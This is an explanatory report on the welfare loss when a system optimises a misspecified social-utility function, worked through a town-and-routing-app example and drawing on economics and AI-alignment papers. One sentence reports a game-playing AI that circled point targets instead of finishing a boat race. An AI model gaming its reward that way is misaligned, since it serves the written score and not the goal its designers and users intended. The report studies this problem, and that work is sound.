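# The welfare loss from optimising a misspecified social-utility function

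## The specified benefit, the true benefit and the loss between them

A social-utility function is a formula that scores each possible way of running a system by how much good it does, counting everyone the system affects. A designer who wants a computer system to serve society has to write this formula down, because a computer can optimise only what someone has written. The written formula usually leaves something out or gets something wrong, so the settings it scores highest are not the ones that would do the most good, and society loses the difference in benefit. Economists have long studied a similar loss, which arises when people consider their own costs and returns but ignore how their decisions affect others.

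The *true benefit* is the social utility that a system produces for its users, people who do not use it and the environment. The *specified benefit* is the designer's written version of social utility, which the system optimises. The *welfare gap* is the true benefit that society forgoes because the system optimises the specified benefit instead.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) put the problem in this form in *POTs*, where they argue that research on fair algorithms misses many of the harms that computer systems do. The title stands for "protective optimization technologies", which are tools that people affected by a system can use to counter its effects from outside, without the operator's help.

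### Meeting the specification and missing the requirement

Researchers on algorithmic fairness typically write a formula for fair treatment and build it into what an algorithm optimises. The formula might require the algorithm to make mistakes at the same rate for different groups. Kulynych and colleagues objected that a provider who does this in good faith can still cause harm. In one of their hypothetical cases, software dispatches police patrols, and its designer assumes that social benefit is highest when the rate of needless dispatches is the same in every district. The software can equalise these rates while police continue to over-police minorities, and the benefit to society might not change at all.

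Their explanation relies on Michael Jackson's distinction between requirements and specifications in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to achieve. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defined a requirement as a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world outside the machine. A specification covers only what the machine and the world share, such as the signals the machine receives and the switches it controls. Programmers can work from the specification alone, but whether their work also brings about the requirement depends on facts about the surrounding world, which Jackson called environment assertions. He wrote the relation as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R must follow from the environment assertions E together with the specification S.

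Jackson's running example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the machine can only switch the motor and read a sensor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. After the motor stops, the car coasts for another 8 inches. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches, the program still meets its specification, S, but the car stops almost four inches too high. The fault is in E, the description of the world, so checking the program against S cannot reveal it.

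Jackson also warned that a new system may change its surroundings in ways that are very hard to predict, and he gave traffic patterns as a notorious case. Kulynych and colleagues describe a later example involving the navigation app Waze. Whenever the highway was busy, the app sent growing numbers of drivers through Leonia, a New Jersey town just outside one of the bridges into New York City. The town became congested at rush hour and briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, which turned out to be illegal.

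*Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), a shorter position paper, makes the argument without mathematics and gives more room to motives. It points out that a route recommendation can treat an app's users fairly by some accepted measure and still congest the streets along the route. Waze at the time had no explicit way of hearing from residents of those streets who did not use the app. The paper also argues that such harm is not always a design accident. A company may have no incentive to put society's welfare before its own, and may deliberately choose a harmful objective.

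Kulynych and colleagues defined the welfare gap for an idealised provider that sincerely wants to do good but gets the social-utility formula wrong. The gap does not account for harm that a company knowingly accepts for profit, which they expected to be larger.

### A town and a routing app

In an invented example, a routing app sends θ hundred cars an hour through a town beside a busy highway, and the company that runs the app chooses θ. The route saves drivers time, but each additional car saves less because the cars slow one another down. The total benefit to drivers is 10θ − θ² units. Noise, fumes and delay reduce residents' welfare by 2 units for every hundred cars.

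The company wants to benefit society and takes "society" to mean its users. Its specified benefit is therefore 10θ − θ². Subtracting the residents' loss of 2θ gives the true benefit, 8θ − θ².

| Hundreds of cars an hour (θ) | Users' gain (specified benefit) | Residents' loss | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

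The specified benefit is highest at five hundred cars an hour, so the company sends that many. The true benefit is highest at four hundred, where it is 16. At five hundred it is 15, so the welfare gap is 1. Diverting one hundred cars an hour back to the highway would reduce the users' benefit by 1 unit and the harm to residents by 2.

A ban on through traffic would be far worse than the app in this example, since at θ = 0 the true benefit is zero and society loses all 16 units. Although the company's formula is wrong about the residents, optimising it still achieves most of the maximum true benefit. Whether the loss is this small in real systems depends on the size of the omission and the shape of the functions.

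### The definitions in symbols

A real system has many settings, and θ then stands for the whole list of them. Kulynych and colleagues wrote Θ for the set of all permitted settings and defined three functions on it:

- U(θ), the provider's utility, is the value that the provider itself draws from the system, such as profit.
- B(θ) is the true benefit, which they also described as social utility from a "god's view".
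- B̂(θ), read "B-hat", is the specified benefit.

The provider tries to maximise both U and B̂, but these aims can conflict, so no single setting may be best for both. Economists call a setting Pareto-optimal when no other setting improves one objective without worsening another. Suppose the routing company earns a little advertising money from every car it sends through the town. Below θ = 5, one more car raises both the company's revenue and its users' gain, so these settings are not Pareto-optimal. From 5 upwards, each extra car raises revenue but reduces the users' gain. All settings from 5 upwards are therefore Pareto-optimal, and the company must choose among them.

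The idealised provider picks the one with the highest specified benefit. In symbols, with "arg max" standing for the setting at which a function is largest, the *chosen parameters* are

θ* = arg max B̂(θ), over all settings that are Pareto-optimal for U and B̂.

The *ideal parameters* are those that the same provider would have picked with the right formula in hand:

θ° = arg max B(θ), over all settings that are Pareto-optimal for U and B.

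In the town, θ* is 5 and θ° is 4, and the advertising revenue affects neither number. The same is true whenever each benefit function has a single highest point. Any move away from that point lowers the benefit, so the point is Pareto-optimal whatever U looks like. Because the provider is generous, its own interest therefore doesn't affect the result. A company that gave some weight to revenue would send more than five hundred cars an hour, and the faulty formula would cause only part of the resulting loss.

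The welfare gap compares the two settings by the true benefit:

welfare gap = B(θ°) − B(θ*) = 16 − 15 = 1.

Kulynych and colleagues define ΔB as B(θ*) − B(θ°), which is −1 in the town, and say that a system induces externalities whenever ΔB is not zero. In ordinary economic usage, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. This report defines the gap as B(θ°) − B(θ*), so that a bigger loss is a bigger number. The gap cannot be negative, because no setting has a higher true benefit than the ideal one.

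A designer can get B̂ wrong in more than one way. Economists often take social utility to be the sum of the utilities of everyone in a population, in which case B̂ has one term for each person. The provider may misjudge what some user needs, so that a term has the wrong value. It may also understand only its users, so that other people's terms are missing, as the residents' are in the town. Kulynych and colleagues illustrated the missing terms with home-rental platforms such as Airbnb. A platform could ensure that hosts accept guests at equal rates across groups and still drive up housing costs for neighbours who don't use it.

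People can still be harmed when the welfare gap is zero. At the ideal setting of four hundred cars an hour, the residents lose 8 units, but the users gain more than that. If the company had known about the residents from the start and chosen this setting, the gap would be zero and the street would still be noisy. Kulynych and colleagues raised a harder version of this point, in which the system's goal is itself the harm. A facial-recognition system for surveillance may work equally well on every skin colour and still take away the whole population's privacy, and a perfect formula does not help with that.

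### Slope, curvature and the margin

An optimiser finds θ* by following the slope of a benefit function, which is the rate at which benefit changes as θ increases. The slope of the users' gain is 10 − 2θ, which is 4 at θ = 3 and 0 at θ = 5. While the slope is above zero, adding cars increases the benefit, and where it reaches zero there is no more to gain. The slope of the true benefit is 8 − 2θ, which reaches 0 at θ = 4 and is −2 at θ = 5. The cars added beyond θ = 4 therefore do net harm, which the specified benefit does not show. The specified slope minus the true slope at a given setting is the *gradient error*. In the town it is 2 at every setting, which is the harm that each additional hundred cars does to the residents.

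*Curvature* is how fast the slope changes. Both functions here have a curvature of −2, so every additional hundred cars lowers the slope by 2. The weaker the curvature, the flatter the peak, and the further a given gradient error shifts it sideways. With several parameters, such as one for each street, each parameter has its own slope. The curvature is then a table of second derivatives, called the Hessian matrix, which also shows how traffic on one street changes the slope for another. In an appendix, Kulynych and colleagues used these quantities to argue that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error when the error is small.

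In economics, "the margin" refers to the slope, and the best-known account of what goes wrong there is Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou observed that business people look at the marginal private net product, which is the return that the last unit of investment brings to them. The marginal social net product counts what the same unit brings to everyone. Self-interest leads people to move resources until the private returns are equal in every use, but the total value of what society produces is greatest only when the social returns are equal. Where the two returns differ at the margin, people therefore do too much of some things and too little of others. They do too much when a service to a paying customer also harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation, and one of Pigou's examples was motor cars wearing out the roads. Medema (2020), in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*,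 traces the concern with harmful side effects to nineteenth-century writers, including Henry Sidgwick, and credits Pigou with analysing it at the margin.

The town fits this description closely. At five hundred cars an hour, another car adds no benefit for the users but still adds noise and delay for the residents. Kulynych and colleagues noted the parallel between ΔB and Pigou's divergence of social and private costs, but they did not develop it. Unlike Pigou's investors, who pursue their own return, the routing company is trying to maximise everyone's benefit but has left some people out of its calculation.

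Even when the formula is right, an optimiser that stops where the slope is zero may have reached a peak that is not the highest. Pigou wrote that the ground is level at the top of every hill, but only one hill is the highest, and a point near its summit may be higher than the summit of any other. Kulynych and colleagues ruled this problem out in their appendix by assuming that U, B and B̂ are all strictly concave, which means that each function curves downwards everywhere and can have only one peak. The town's functions are also strictly concave.

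## Choosing the true benefit and the optimum to compare with

The welfare gap of 1 in the town depends on counting drivers and residents equally, leaving the company's revenue out of the total, and comparing five hundred cars an hour with the best possible setting. A different choice on any of these can change the gap or remove it.

### Whose benefit counts

People who say that a system should have the right goals may mean its operator's goals or society's. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment* from *social alignment*. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

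In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but leaves it running. Alignment fails only at the social level here, because Mark got what he wanted but society is harmed. In a variant of this example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The same model then also fails by his own standard, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

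The routing company resembles the dismayed Mark. It wants to benefit society but has forgotten the residents, so its system fails by the company's own standard. Korinek and Balwit noted that a perfectly altruistic operator would only have to achieve direct alignment, since its goals would already be society's. They added that a supposed altruist becomes a dictator whenever it is wrong about society's preferences, and that this is a serious risk where no democratic process corrects the error. The idealised provider of Kulynych and colleagues is an altruist that is wrong in this way, and the welfare gap is the resulting loss of welfare.

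An analyst who counts everyone must still choose how to combine their gains and losses. Adding them up with equal weights gives a utilitarian welfare function. A Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores each option by how well the worst-off person fares. If drivers and residents start out equally well off, every car sent through the town leaves the residents further behind, so the best Rawlsian setting is no cars at all, and even four hundred an hour is too many.

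Society may also decide that some losses do not count. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations with competing AI systems. When one improves its system and wins customers, the other loses, sometimes heavily. Most societies allow this as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. A formula that omits the rival's losses is therefore not necessarily wrong, though one that omits the noise residents suffer probably is.

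Misjudging users and forgetting non-users both make the specified benefit B̂ differ from the true benefit B, so the welfare gap includes the resulting losses. A system whose goal is itself harmful, such as face recognition for surveillance, is harder to classify. Kulynych and colleagues counted its harm as an externality even when the provider maximises the true benefit. But ΔB is then zero, so there is no externality by their own definition.

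The settings allowed in the comparison determine whether the gap includes such a harm. If every permitted setting is a version of the surveillance system, the best version has no gap. If switching the system off is also permitted, and the lost privacy outweighs the system's benefits, then "off" is the best setting and running any version leaves a gap. Korinek and Balwit raised this possibility when they wrote that some forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to be worth any benefit. Kulynych and colleagues also described software that allocates unsafe housing, where even the fairest allocation harms every tenant. That allocation is the best setting only if repairing the flats is not an option.

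### Why specifications stay incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argued that even a careful designer routinely cannot write the true benefit down correctly, for reasons that economists and lawyers know from contracts. A complete contract would state what the hired person receives for every action in every possible circumstance, but real contracts cover far less. An order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday, at $200, does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

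People drafting a contract cannot think of every circumstance, and writing terms for the unlikely ones may cost more than it is worth. Some circumstances matter to both sides, but no court could verify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour. Designers overlook side effects, engineering time is expensive, and known learning methods cannot handle some things that people value. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that earned points without finishing the race. In the routing case, the company may never have thought about the residents, may have decided that a survey was too expensive, or may have no way to turn noise into a number.

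Some omissions are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a matter open because they expect to know more later, or because a court with better information can settle it. Similarly, a designer can release a system with a provisional formula and revise it afterwards. The designer has to weigh the harm done in the meantime against what they would have learned by delaying the release.

Contracts work despite their omissions because law and custom fill the gaps. A woman hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract does not mention, since she could lose money, her reputation or her self-respect by breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase and will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, B̂ will almost never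 equal B, and a designer needs to know how much welfare is lost by optimising B̂ instead of B.

### What the choice rule implies

The idealised provider's own utility, U, has no effect on its choice when a single setting maximises the specified benefit, B̂. When several settings tie for the highest B̂, U just breaks the tie, because only the tied settings with the highest U are Pareto-optimal.

In their appendix, Kulynych and colleagues also assume that the slope of B̂ is close to zero at the chosen setting. The choice rule already makes the slope exactly zero at any smooth peak inside the permitted range, so the assumption matters only at the edge of the range. If the road could carry no more than three hundred cars an hour, the company would send three hundred, although the slope of its specified benefit there is still 4. A company with the right formula would do the same, so there would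 be no gap.

Kulynych and colleagues say they focus on negative externalities, ΔB < 0, because they are analysing harms. But ΔB can never be positive under their definitions, because no setting is better than the ideal one.

Externalities can also be positive. Korinek and Balwit mention a tool for scientific discovery that is worth far more to society than to its developer. Suppose that traffic through the town disturbed nobody and brought the shopkeepers 2 units of trade for every hundred cars. The true benefit would then be 12θ − θ², which is highest at six hundred cars an hour, where it is 36. The company, still maximising 10θ − θ², would send five hundred, and the true benefit would be 35. The shopkeepers would gain 10 units even though the company ignored them, but there would still be a welfare gap of 1 because the company sends too few cars. Overlooking a harm of 2 units per hundred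 cars would produce the same gap.

### Error and self-interest

U drops out only because the provider is so generous. Kulynych and colleagues noted that research on fair algorithms usually combines the provider's utility and a measure of fairness into one objective, or maximises one subject to a limit on the other. Self-interest then affects the result, and one can ask how much of the gap comes from self-interest and how much from the wrong formula.

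Suppose advertising brings the company U = 12θ − θ² units, which is highest at six hundred cars an hour. The company maximises the sum of U and its specified benefit. If it has the right formula, it maximises

(12θ − θ²) + (8θ − θ²) = 20θ − 2θ²

and sends five hundred cars an hour. It knows exactly what the residents suffer and still sends a hundred more than the ideal, so the whole gap of 1 comes from self-interest. The table shows what happens when the formula is wrong as well. A "generous" company maximises the specified benefit alone, and a "self-interested" one maximises the sum.

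| Residents' harm per hundred cars, as specified | Specified benefit | Generous company: setting | Gap | Self-interested company: setting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 8θ − θ² | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 10θ − θ² | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6θ − θ² | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4θ − θ² | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Leaving the residents out of the formula raises the self-interested company's gap from 1 to 2.25, while counting their harm at twice its real size lowers the gap to 0.25. The exaggeration alone would create a gap of 1, because a generous company would send too few cars. Self-interest alone would also create a gap of 1, but by sending too many cars, so the two errors partly offset each other. If the formula triples the harm, they cancel exactly.

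A small error adds much more to the loss when self-interest has already moved the setting away from the ideal. At four hundred cars an hour the slope of the true benefit is zero, so a slight move in either direction barely reduces it. At five hundred the slope is −2, so each extra car reduces the benefit. If the formula puts the harm at 1.8 units instead of 2, the generous company sends 410 cars an hour instead of 400, and its gap rises from 0 to 0.01. The self-interested company sends 505 instead of 500, and its gap rises from 1 to 1.1025. The extra loss is about ten times as large for the self-interested company, even though its setting moved half as far.

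In general, if the formula understates the harm by e units per hundred cars, the gaps are

generous company: e²/4

self-interested company: (1 + e/4)² = 1 + e/2 + e²/16.

The term e/2 is called first-order because it is proportional to the error. When e is small, e/2 is far larger than the terms in e². When e is negative, e/2 reduces the gap, which is how exaggerating the harm can help. Random errors do not help. If the self-interested company were equally likely to understate or overstate the harm by 2 units, its average gap would be 1.25, compared with 1 under the correct formula. To reduce the gap by exaggerating, someone has to know in which direction self-interest distorts the company's choice and roughly by how much.

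In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated a general result of this kind, the theory of the second best. An optimal economy meets several conditions at once, such as prices being equal to marginal costs. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay critical of the theory, explains that when two or more conditions fail, correcting one of them may not help, and breaking another might help. In the town, the correct formula does not serve society best as long as the company gives weight to its revenue.

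Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described a similar effect in employment. A school can measure its pupils' test scores but not their creativity. If it pays teachers by test scores, they will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better even though it ignores the scores. They suggested that the designer of a self-driving car may likewise need to reward speed less than is technically possible, because consideration for other drivers is so much harder to reward.

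Second-best theory does not justify leaving a faulty formula alone. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, criticised both general rules for piecemeal improvement and attempts to show that the first-best rules still apply. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* finds no general presumption in favour of any policy, including the status quo. Whether correcting a formula would help therefore depends on the case, especially the provider's incentives.

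How much of the loss comes from error and how much from self-interest also depends on whether the true benefit includes the company's revenue. The gaps in the table all exclude it. If society counts the company's owners like everyone else, the true benefit becomes 20θ − 2θ², which is what the self-interested company maximises when it has the right formula. Five hundred cars an hour is then ideal, and self-interest causes no loss. Omitting the residents' harm and doubling it now each reduce the true benefit by half a unit, because self-interest no longer creates a bad incentive for the doubling to offset.

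### Does a "god's view" exist?

One objection to the welfare gap is that there may be no true benefit function to calculate it from. Suppose three equally large groups in the town must decide whether Ash, Birch or Cedar Street takes the through traffic. From best to worst, the first group ranks the streets Ash, Birch, Cedar, the second ranks them Birch, Cedar, Ash, and the third ranks them Cedar, Ash, Birch. Two of the three groups prefer Ash to Birch, two prefer Birch to Cedar, and two prefer Cedar to Ash, so the majority preferences form a cycle and no street is the best.

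Korinek and Balwit traced this observation to Condorcet in 1785 and credited the economist Kenneth Arrow with generalising it. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few modest conditions and always give a complete and consistent ranking for society, unless one person dictates the result.

A sum of utilities avoids the circle because it counts how much each person gains or loses, which rankings leave out. Someone therefore has to decide how a unit of one person's gain compares with a unit of another's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, citing Arrow and Amartya Sen, concluded that any coherent social welfare function requires collective judgements about which values to pursue and will inevitably conflict with some people's values. The town's formula makes such a judgement by treating a unit of noise for residents as equal to a unit of saved time for drivers, and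 measuring the noise cannot show whether that is right.

Kulynych and colleagues shared some of these doubts about their own model. They repeated Sen's criticisms of theories that judge everything by its consequences, measure value by subjective utility and maximise total welfare regardless of who gets it. They also warned that politics and unequal power can skew what people take to be the true benefit. For instance, if the routing company paid for the noise study, the residents would have reason to check the study's figures.

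Another objection is that even if the ideal exists, it is not a fair standard. Kulynych and colleagues compared ΔB to the neoclassical account of externalities, in which an inefficiency makes the outcome worse than the optimum without it, and cited Carl Dahlman's *The Problem of Externality* (1979). Dahlman described such a comparison but rejected it. In the method he rejected, economists first model an economy without externalities and find its optimum. They then add externalities, get a worse outcome and conclude that the government must intervene.

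Dahlman's argument, which builds on Ronald Coase's objection to corrective charges, starts with a steel mill whose smoke dirties a laundry owner's washing. She could pay the mill to emit less. If she does not, Dahlman reasoned, she must expect the costs of negotiating a deal and checking that the mill keeps to it to exceed what clean washing is worth to her. The ideal economy has no smoke problem only because the model leaves out these transaction costs. Dahlman compared this to a transport economist working out the best railway fares between Los Angeles and New York by first assuming that transport costs nothing. If the model includes the costs of bargaining, the economy with the smoke may already be as good as any that people can reach. Anyone who then calls the smoke a market failure is assuming that the government could do better, which Dahlman regarded as a value judgement.

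Dahlman drew on Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which criticised Arrow's work on invention. Demsetz wrote that much of the economics of public policy presents a choice between "an ideal norm" and an imperfect existing arrangement (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). He called this the nirvana approach and contrasted it with one that compares real arrangements with each other.

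### Benchmarks within reach

The ideal setting in a welfare gap is more attainable than Dahlman's frictionless economy because it comes from the same set of permitted settings as the chosen one. The company could start sending four hundred cars an hour tomorrow. However, the comparison ignores the cost of finding out that four hundred is the right number and of running the system accordingly. Kulynych and colleagues doubted that Waze could afford to account for everyone's needs and every street's peculiarities, even if it knew them all.

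An analyst can then subtract these costs from the welfare gap, which is one unit here. If studying the residents' losses and changing the routes would cost 1.5 units, correcting the formula would leave society half a unit worse off, and the company should keep sending five hundred cars. If they would cost 0.2 units, the correction would be worth 0.8 units. The welfare gap is the most that a perfect formula could be worth to society before these costs are subtracted.

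Dahlman accepted benchmarks of this kind. He favoured asking whether the benefits of changing the present situation exceed the costs, which requires no ideal. He also accepted a version of the economist William Baumol's proposal to aim for minimum standards of acceptability, since nobody has enough information to calculate the optimum. He thought this made second-best theory irrelevant, because the best reachable state would be the first best. The disagreement is largely about names, since a self-interested company that exaggerates the residents' harm still does less damage whether the result is called first best or second best.

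Disagreement about how to weigh people's interests is more serious, but its effect on the gap can be calculated. Suppose society counts each unit of the residents' loss w times as heavily as a unit of the drivers' gain. The true benefit is then 10θ − θ² − 2wθ. As long as w is no more than 5, the ideal setting is 5 − w, and the gap at 500 cars an hour is w². The gap is 0.25 if the residents get half the drivers' weight and 4 if they get double. Anyone who gives the residents any weight at all will still agree that 500 cars is too many. Everyone for whom w is above 0.25 will also prefer 450 to 500, but only those for whom w is above 1.5 will prefer 300 to 400.

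Korinek and Balwit proposed building social alignment on agreement of this limited kind. People may agree that option A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B and C compare. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a partial ordering. On Korinek and Balwit's definition, a system is socially aligned if its choices do not contradict the rankings society generally agrees on. Human rights similarly rule out certain choices and leave many others open. Where people disagree and the choice cannot be left to the operator, Korinek and Balwit thought governance should settle it. Lipsey reached a related conclusion about economic policy, that practical advice requires narrower objectives than the welfare of the whole community.

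Comparing two feasible systems, as Demsetz recommended, does not require knowing the ideal. To choose between 500 and 450 cars an hour, an analyst needs to know only that with 450 the drivers would lose 0.25 units and the residents would gain 1. The net gain of 0.75 is also a minimum for the welfare gap, because the ideal setting must be at least as good as 450 cars. The comparison cannot show how much better an untried setting would be, and someone still has to measure the true benefit under both systems.

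## Calculating the loss from a small error

If the error is small, a designer can estimate the welfare loss from the gradient error and the curvature, without first finding the ideal setting. The loss grows with the square of the gradient error, so halving that error removes about three quarters of the loss.

### One parameter

Write the specified benefit as the true benefit plus an error that can vary with the setting:

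B̂(θ) = B(θ) + e(θ).

In the town, the company leaves out the residents' loss of 2θ, so e(θ) = 2θ. The gradient error, g, is the slope of e, which is 2 at every setting.

At the ideal setting, θ°, the true benefit has a slope of zero, so the specified benefit has a slope of g. At four hundred cars an hour, the company's formula therefore still shows a gain of about 2 units for each extra hundred cars, and the company adds more. As it does so, the specified slope falls at a rate given by the curvature of B̂. Let k̂ be the size of this curvature without its minus sign. The slope starts at g and falls by k̂ per unit of θ, so it reaches zero after a move of about g/k̂:

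θ* − θ° ≈ g/k̂.

In the town this is 2/2 = 1, which takes the company from four hundred cars an hour to five hundred.

The cost of the move depends on the curvature of the true benefit, whose size is k. The true slope is zero at θ° and falls by k per unit, so after a move of d it is −kd. Its average over the whole move is half of that, −kd/2. Multiplying the average slope by the distance d gives the loss, which economists draw as a triangle:

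welfare gap ≈ ½ k (θ* − θ°)².

Substituting the first result into the second gives kg²/(2k̂²). If the company has the curvature right, so that k̂ = k, this simplifies to

welfare gap ≈ g²/(2k).

For the town, the formula gives 2²/(2 × 2) = 1, the same gap as in the table of settings. If the company also overestimates the drivers' gain by 2 units per hundred cars, its gradient error becomes 4 and its specified benefit becomes 12θ − θ², so it sends six hundred cars an hour. The true benefit there is 12 instead of 16, a gap of 4. The formula also gives 4²/(2 × 2) = 4, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The formula is exact here because the town's functions have the same curvature everywhere, but it is an approximation for other functions.

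When the company gets the curvature wrong, the curvature of B̂ determines how far the setting moves, and the true curvature determines how much welfare that move loses. Suppose the company counts the residents correctly but underestimates how much the cars slow one another down, and writes 8θ − 0.8θ² instead of 8θ − θ². The gradient error at four hundred cars an hour is 1.6, and the curvature of B̂ is also 1.6 in size, so the setting moves by 1 and the gap is again 1. Underestimating congestion by a fifth therefore loses as much welfare as ignoring the residents. Dividing by the true curvature, 2, would wrongly give a move of 0.8 and a gap of 0.64.

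An analyst studying a system that is already running can work from the chosen setting instead. The specified slope is zero there, so the true slope is −g, with g measured at that setting. The gap is then about

(slope of B at θ*)²/(2k).

With either faulty formula, the company sends five hundred cars an hour. At that level, the slope of the true benefit is −2, so the gap is 4/4 = 1. The analyst can calculate this without knowing the company's formula, but must measure how the true benefit responds to a small change in traffic and how quickly that response changes.

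### Errors that cost nothing

Adding a constant to the specified benefit does not change its slope, so the setting stays the same. If the company added 100 units to the benefit at every level of traffic, it would still send five hundred cars an hour and the gap would still be 1. An error in the total is therefore a poor guide to the loss. At five hundred cars an hour, the company's original formula gives a benefit of 25 when the true benefit is 15, but correcting the formula would raise the true benefit by only 1 unit.

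Doubling the true benefit at every setting is also harmless if the company maximises B̂ alone. The doubled formula, 16θ − 2θ², has the wrong slope everywhere except at four hundred cars an hour, where both slopes are zero, so the company still chooses the ideal setting. Doubling would matter if the company added B̂ to its own revenue, because society's benefit would then count twice as much in the sum.

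A result about language models has the same form. Developers often train a model to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for differing from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) calculated the loss when the learned reward is wrong, scoring each model by the true reward minus the penalty. The loss is at most η times the variance of the reward error across the possible responses to a prompt, where a larger η means a weaker penalty.

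Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the bound is quadratic in the error. If the learned reward is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, the variance and the loss are both zero. For small errors, the loss is about half of Zhao and colleagues' bound, or η/2 times the variance. This corresponds to g²/(2k) with curvature k = 1/η. When the penalty is weak, the objective is flat, so training moves the model further in response to the same error.

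### The same distance, different losses

The distance between the chosen and ideal settings does not determine the loss. The table compares three towns that differ only in the curvature of the benefit, and each company uses the correct curvature for its town.

| Size of curvature (k) | Loss from sending 100 cars an hour too many | Extra cars an hour caused by a gradient error of 2 | Loss from that error |
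|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 25 | 0.25 |

An extra hundred cars cause little loss in the first town, where the peak is flat, and sixteen times as much in the third, where it is sharper. For a given error in the gradient, however, the loss is larger in the first town. The flatter peak lets the error move the setting further, and because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the extra distance outweighs the flatness. A flat peak is therefore better when the designer can control the setting only roughly, but a sharp one is better if the main uncertainty is about the residents' harm per car.

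Where the curvature varies, its smallest and largest values still limit the loss. The course notes *CPSC 536C Grad Descent 3* state the limits for a cost to be minimised, which is the negative of a benefit. If the size of the curvature is between α and β everywhere, the loss is between α/2 and β/2 times the squared distance from the optimum. The loss is also at most the squared slope divided by 2α and, according to another set of teaching notes, *Strong Convexity*, at least the squared slope divided by 2β.

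According to the second set of notes, the optimum can be far away even when the slope is small. Suppose the slope of the true benefit at the current setting is −0.1. If the curvature is 2, the system is 5 cars an hour from the optimum and the loss is 0.0025. If the curvature is 0.01, it is 1,000 cars an hour away and the loss is 0.5.

### Several parameters

Suppose the town has two streets that can take the traffic, Ash Street and Birch Street, and the company sends x hundred cars an hour down one and y hundred down the other. Drivers gain 15x + 15y − x² − y² − xy units. The term xy is there because the two streets meet at a junction, where cars from one delay cars from the other. The residents of each street lose 3 units for every hundred cars that pass them, so the true benefit is

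B(x, y) = 12x + 12y − x² − y² − xy.

It is highest at x = 4 and y = 4, where it is 48.

The gradient error is now a list of two numbers, one for each street. The curvature is the Hessian, a table with −2 in the two diagonal places, for the effect of each street's traffic on its own slope, and −1 in the other two, for its effect on the other street's slope. Dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of this table. With H for the Hessian of B, Ĥ for that of B̂ and g for the gradient error at the ideal setting, the formulas become

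θ* − θ° ≈ −Ĥ⁻¹g

welfare gap ≈ −½ (θ* − θ°)ᵀ H (θ* − θ°),

where the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. The minus signs are there because the curvature at a peak is negative. If the company has the curvature right, the gap is about −½ gᵀH⁻¹g.

The table shows four versions of the company's formula. In the last column, exactly 800 cars an hour must go through the town, and the company chooses only how to divide them.

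| Residents' harm in the formula | Gradient error (Ash, Birch) | Chosen setting (x, y) | Gap | Gap with the total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for both streets | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing for both streets | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing for Ash only | 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Missing for Ash, doubled for Birch | 3, −3 | 7, 1 | 9 | 9 |

Leaving out Ash Street's residents changes the traffic on Birch Street too. The extra cars from Ash delay drivers at the junction, so the company takes a hundred cars an hour off Birch, even though its formula for Birch is correct.

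Forgetting the residents of both streets causes no more welfare loss than forgetting those of one. When the company forgets both, it sends too many cars but divides them properly. When it forgets only Ash, the total is closer to the ideal, but the division is wrong. Errors in the total and errors in the division cause different losses because the curvature differs by direction. The curvature is 3 in size when traffic rises on both streets together, since the cars delay one another at the junction, but only 1 when cars move from one street to the other. The errors in the second and fourth rows are the same size, but the fourth causes three times the loss because it lies in the direction with less curvature.

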